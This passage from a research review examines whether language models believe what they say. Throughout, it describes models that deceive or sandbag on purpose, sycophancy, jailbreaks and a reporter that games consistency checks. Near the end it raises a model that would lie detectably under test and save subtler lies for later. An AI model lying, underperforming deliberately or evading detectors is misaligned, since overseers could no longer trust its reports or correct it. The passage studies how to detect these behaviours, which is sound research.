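where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a. If three of five wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The pattern remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Reasoning also greatly reduced the number of problems on which the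 model was usually wrong, so the remaining errors were fewer but more alike.

The reason different models share mistakes is less clear. Hossain and colleagues tested whether training on preferences between responses was responsible. When they trained three small models this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is evidence that preference training is not enough on its own to cause shared mistakes, though the much more extensive training of frontier models could have a different effect.

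Models may make the same mistakes because they share training text, since developers all draw heavily on the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests this explanation, along with similar designs and similar later training. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same company or with the same underlying design, but such models may share both text and design. None of these studies varied how much text two models shared. Researchers could do so by training pairs of small models on text with more or less overlap and planting a known misconception in the shared part.

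## Can a model give consistent answers that it does not believe?

A model can give consistent answers that it doesn't believe. It might be lying and deliberately keeping its answers consistent, its developers might have trained its answers to agree, or it might be playing a character whose views are consistent. But a model that keeps repeating a mistake may also sincerely believe it.

A model that lies by making up each answer separately is easy to catch. If it has an even chance of contradicting itself on each of ten pairs of related questions, it will avoid all ten contradictions about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). A more capable liar would work out what else would be true if its story were true and answer accordingly, much as an actor does without meaning to deceive anyone. Its answers could then be as consistent as honest ones.

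### Reporting what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that could pass consistency checks without reporting what it knows, and without intending to lie. Its example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the building carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences might let a robber take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. The system would need information about the tampering to predict that video. A second component, the reporter, reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

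People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A direct translator turns the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
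|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it behind a fake picture | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains cases like the top two rows, so it can't distinguish the reporters. If people mislabel a few cases, training will favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistakes. The human simulator could also pass consistency checks, as can a probe that follows a character's opinion.

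Christiano and colleagues looked for a training rule that would favour the direct translator, and tried to imagine a situation in which each candidate would fail. One candidate penalised complicated or slow reporters, because simulating a person takes a lot of work. It could fail if the predictor represented the room atom by atom, because finding the diamond in that representation might take even more work.

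### Looking for inconsistencies between cases

Another of their proposals penalises reporters whose answers to different cases are inconsistent. Suppose two robberies are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and the inconsistency might expose it.

They also give a subtler example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, and a harmless-looking pattern of actions, X, makes camera tampering likely. After X, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence a 1% chance, so the camera shows a diamond about half the time. People don't understand X and would give each a 1% chance. When the camera shows a diamond, a human simulator therefore assigns the two explanations equal probability, and accepting one removes the reason to accept the other. Over many cases, it would report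 tampering 25% of the time, a safe diamond 25% of the time, and both less than 1% of the time. The two reports are negatively correlated, since if they were independent it would give both about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). A direct translator's reports would not show this correlation.

A reporter could learn to adjust its answers to remove the correlation. Christiano and colleagues call this playing the "look consistent game" and suspect that there is always a dishonest way to win. If there were no dishonest way to win, consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth.

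A dishonest reporter might pass the check with little more computation than an honest one. In this example, it has to find out where people's expectations about X are wrong, which seems to require running the enormous predictor many times, but a model only twice as large as the human one might find the same errors. If the predictor were a trillion times as large as the human model, consulting this medium-sized model would add very little computation in comparison. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some other check might give honesty a large advantage. The argument shows how a consistency check could fail, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

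In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes several that relied on some form of consistency. Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. For example, if a robber put up a fake screen faster in each of a series of robberies, a human simulator would report theft until the screen moved too fast for the camera to catch, and then suddenly report that the diamond was safe. But a small change in the predictor's internal state may correspond to a large change in the world. If the predictor stores sentences, for instance, adding "not" changes the state only slightly but reverses the meaning, so a direct translator's answers would jump too.

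Other entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers were useful to a second AI system. A dishonest reporter could then use made-up answers as a code, so some entrants added consistency rules to prevent this. But the reporter could still hide the code in answers that nothing else constrains, such as those about events on the far side of the Moon.

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter is consistent. A direct translator is consistent because the relevant parts of the predictor are related in the right way, while a human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that fits the video. They had no precise definition of a reason for consistency. Experiments that alter an internal state to see whether a self-report changes address a similar question, although they test for one cause at a time.

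### Training a model to give matching answers

Developers sometimes have good reasons to train for consistency. A user might write "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a question to which A is the wrong answer, and a sycophantic model will often agree. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore such remarks in two ways. In one method, they recorded a model's answer to the plain question and trained it to give the same answer when the remark was present. In the other, they trained the model's activations to match, using

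loss = average of ‖h(question with remark) − h₀(plain question)‖²,

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers every layer and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

Both methods made models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, less sycophantic, and neither needed correct answers. On two of the five models, training on answers also raised accuracy on a general test by about two standard errors. Training on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5, mostly gave worse results. Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one set of jailbreaks, matching answers cut the success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

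The training makes a model stick to whatever it said first, right or wrong. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and in their jailbreak experiments they used only requests the model had refused in their plain form. Similarly, a model that answers the plain question with a popular misconception will learn to repeat it whatever the user thinks.

Matching answers can come from different internal states. When Gemma 3 4B was trained on answers, its activations for the two versions of a question moved further apart, even as its answers became more alike.

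This kind of training also weakens a consistency check as evidence of belief. For example, if models with a belief pass a check 90% of the time and models without it pass 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a pass raises the probability of belief from 0.5 to 0.90. If training raises those rates to 98% and 80%, the ratio drops to about 1.2, and a pass raises the probability from 0.5 to only 0.55. The training may also have improved the model, perhaps by making it rely more on its knowledge and less on the user's opinion, but researchers need a different check to find out, because the one used in training can no longer show much about that.

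### Believing a fact or playing along

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) faced this problem in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, where they tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on invented documents about many false facts, with each fact placed in the prompt before its document, and then tested it on new false facts. They wanted the model to treat these facts as things it knew, not to role-play believing them. They therefore counted a response as a sign of belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning.

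By this measure, the original model showed belief in only 9% of its responses to simple questions. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from. A model trained on 10,000 facts showed belief in 86%. In a further experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a trained model for relying on facts without mentioning their source. The reward therefore targeted the sign that had distinguished playing along from believing. It raised the model's scores, but the researchers warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

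Other checks gave mixed results. When a user challenged their answers twice, the trained models abandoned the false facts more often than models retrained on a single fact did. Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These were common when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, but in the trained models they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This rarity is better evidence of belief than the scores, because the training never rewarded the absence of these words. But the words also became rarer for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so the training may have made them a weaker sign of disbelief as well as changing what the model believed.

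### Models trained to hide a belief

Detecting lies is harder than checking consistency, because it requires finding a belief that contradicts what the model says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. To test a detector, the researchers needed models that held beliefs that they denied. They surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence of such beliefs in most of them. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically.

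They then trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some treat the user as a woman, or as a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others invent academic citations, praise themselves over rival models, or deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. All of them write out reasoning that mentions the hidden belief or behaviour before they answer, but deny it in the answer when a user asks directly.

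To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. But the models had trained on examples of such reasoning and might have learned to write it without relying on it. So the researchers also gave some of the models unfamiliar tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. To translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, for example, a model has to choose between "allé" for a man and "allée" for a woman. On such tasks, models with a belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time if based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% if based on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. For the other seven models, the only evidence of belief is the written reasoning.

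The researchers tested four lie detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the model's reasoning, and rates its confidence that the model lied.
- An instruction probe learns to tell activations under honest instructions from activations under deceptive ones.
- A "did you lie?" probe reads the model's activations as it answers that question.
- An unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the statement, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

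They first tried the detectors on lies told under instruction. They gave 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions that each model could answer and prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The detectors performed very differently on the 13 trained models. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 0.5.

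| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because the researchers had set the cut-off using ordinary conversations, and that cut-off was wrong for these models.

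Only the judge did well on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of that success comes from how the researchers verified the beliefs. They discarded responses whose reasoning gave no sign of the belief, which removed the cases that a judge reading the reasoning would be most likely to miss. Any such test is similarly circular, because showing that a model disbelieves its own statement is already a kind of lie detection. A model that hid its belief everywhere, including in its reasoning, would never qualify for the test.

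Two of the other detectors, the instruction probe and the unrelated questions, were also near chance on ordinary models that the researchers had only instructed to keep the user's gender secret, so they may not suit this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed models, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help in a wider audit but can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal".

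Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also found that how well detectors work depends on the kind of deception. They trained 2,000 instruction probes on Gemma 2 9B, and the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance. With the standard instructions, a probe scored 0.374 on falsehoods that the model told under pressure, which is worse than guessing. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697, but the researchers chose those instructions after seeing the results.

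Role-play is a particular problem for these tests. Natarajan and colleagues note that instruction probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, although an actor isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model told to play a role might sincerely adopt the character's belief. The test would then wrongly label its false statement as a lie, and would count a detector that correctly found no lie as mistaken.

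### Reading an answer that a model withholds

In some criminal investigations, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted this idea to multiple-choice questions. The method records a model's activations at the end of each option, using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. From these it calculates a direction,

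w = average of (activation at the right option − average activation at the wrong options).

For a new question, the method gives each option the score r = activation · w and takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises. If the scores are 2.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and the model chooses the option that scored 0.3, the gap of 1.8 suggests that the model recognises a different answer from the one it gave.

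Dingeto instructed eight models to answer wrongly, and the method recovered the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions whose answers the models had not learned, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing. It reached 0.93 on a model that another team had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. After training designed to remove dangerous knowledge, the score on one model fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers it had never learned. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that no longer has it.

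The direction also seems to affect a model's answers. When Dingeto moved the activations at a wrong option along this direction, one model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is some evidence that the information guides answers, as a belief would, rather than just being stored, as it may be in the "quirky" models trained to make systematic errors.

These results look much better than those for the lie detectors, but the task is easier. The method only has to rank a few options within one question, and the right answer is among them. It was also used to find ordinary facts, whereas Cooney and colleagues mostly asked models about their own hidden behaviour. It was harder to tell whether a model that answered wrongly was hiding the right answer or didn't know it, with an AUROC of 0.72 on a model that Dingeto had trained to underperform. Developers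 can also train a model to defeat the readout.

### What makes a false story harder to sustain?

Unexpected follow-up questions should make deception harder. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the checks compare randomly chosen cases, a dishonest reporter has to prepare for a vast number of possible comparisons, and honesty may become the easiest policy. None of these experiments measured that extra work, but they tested follow-up questions as lie detectors. The unrelated questions detected instructed lies but did not work on the trained models.

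Direct challenges are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against implanted false facts over four turns by pointing out contradictions. Models retrained on false documents often argued back, citing supporting details from the invented world. Making these models reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had no consistent effect either. The researchers treated this firmness as a sign of belief, which was reasonable in their experiment. But Cooney and colleagues told the model in half of their lying prompts to keep up the lie if challenged, so firmness can also be part of the deception.

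How a belief affects a model's actions may be more revealing, because acting on a false story usually has drawbacks. A model can easily deny knowing that the user is a woman, but to keep up the pretence in French it would have to risk using the wrong grammatical gender for her. The translation test caught models that used the right gender despite their denials. However, those models had been trained only to deny the belief when asked directly, not to hide it in their translations. Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models' choices match their stated probabilities doesn't show whether actions would reveal a hidden belief, since those models had no reason to hide anything. Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect this way, because the false action in a test of ability is just a wrong answer, which has little consequence for the model and looks the same as ignorance.

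Internal evidence can help there, especially when combined with behaviour. On the password-protected model, Dingeto's readout distinguished concealment from ignorance with an AUROC of 0.89, and a detector that used only the model's outputs scored 0.85. Together they reached 0.93. As a similar precaution for the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues had proposed training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reported tampering.

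Cooney and colleagues didn't test their detectors on models trained to evade them. They also say a capable model might recognise that a lie detector is being tested, tell detectable lies during the test, and save subtler ones for later. They know of no study that has examined this directly.
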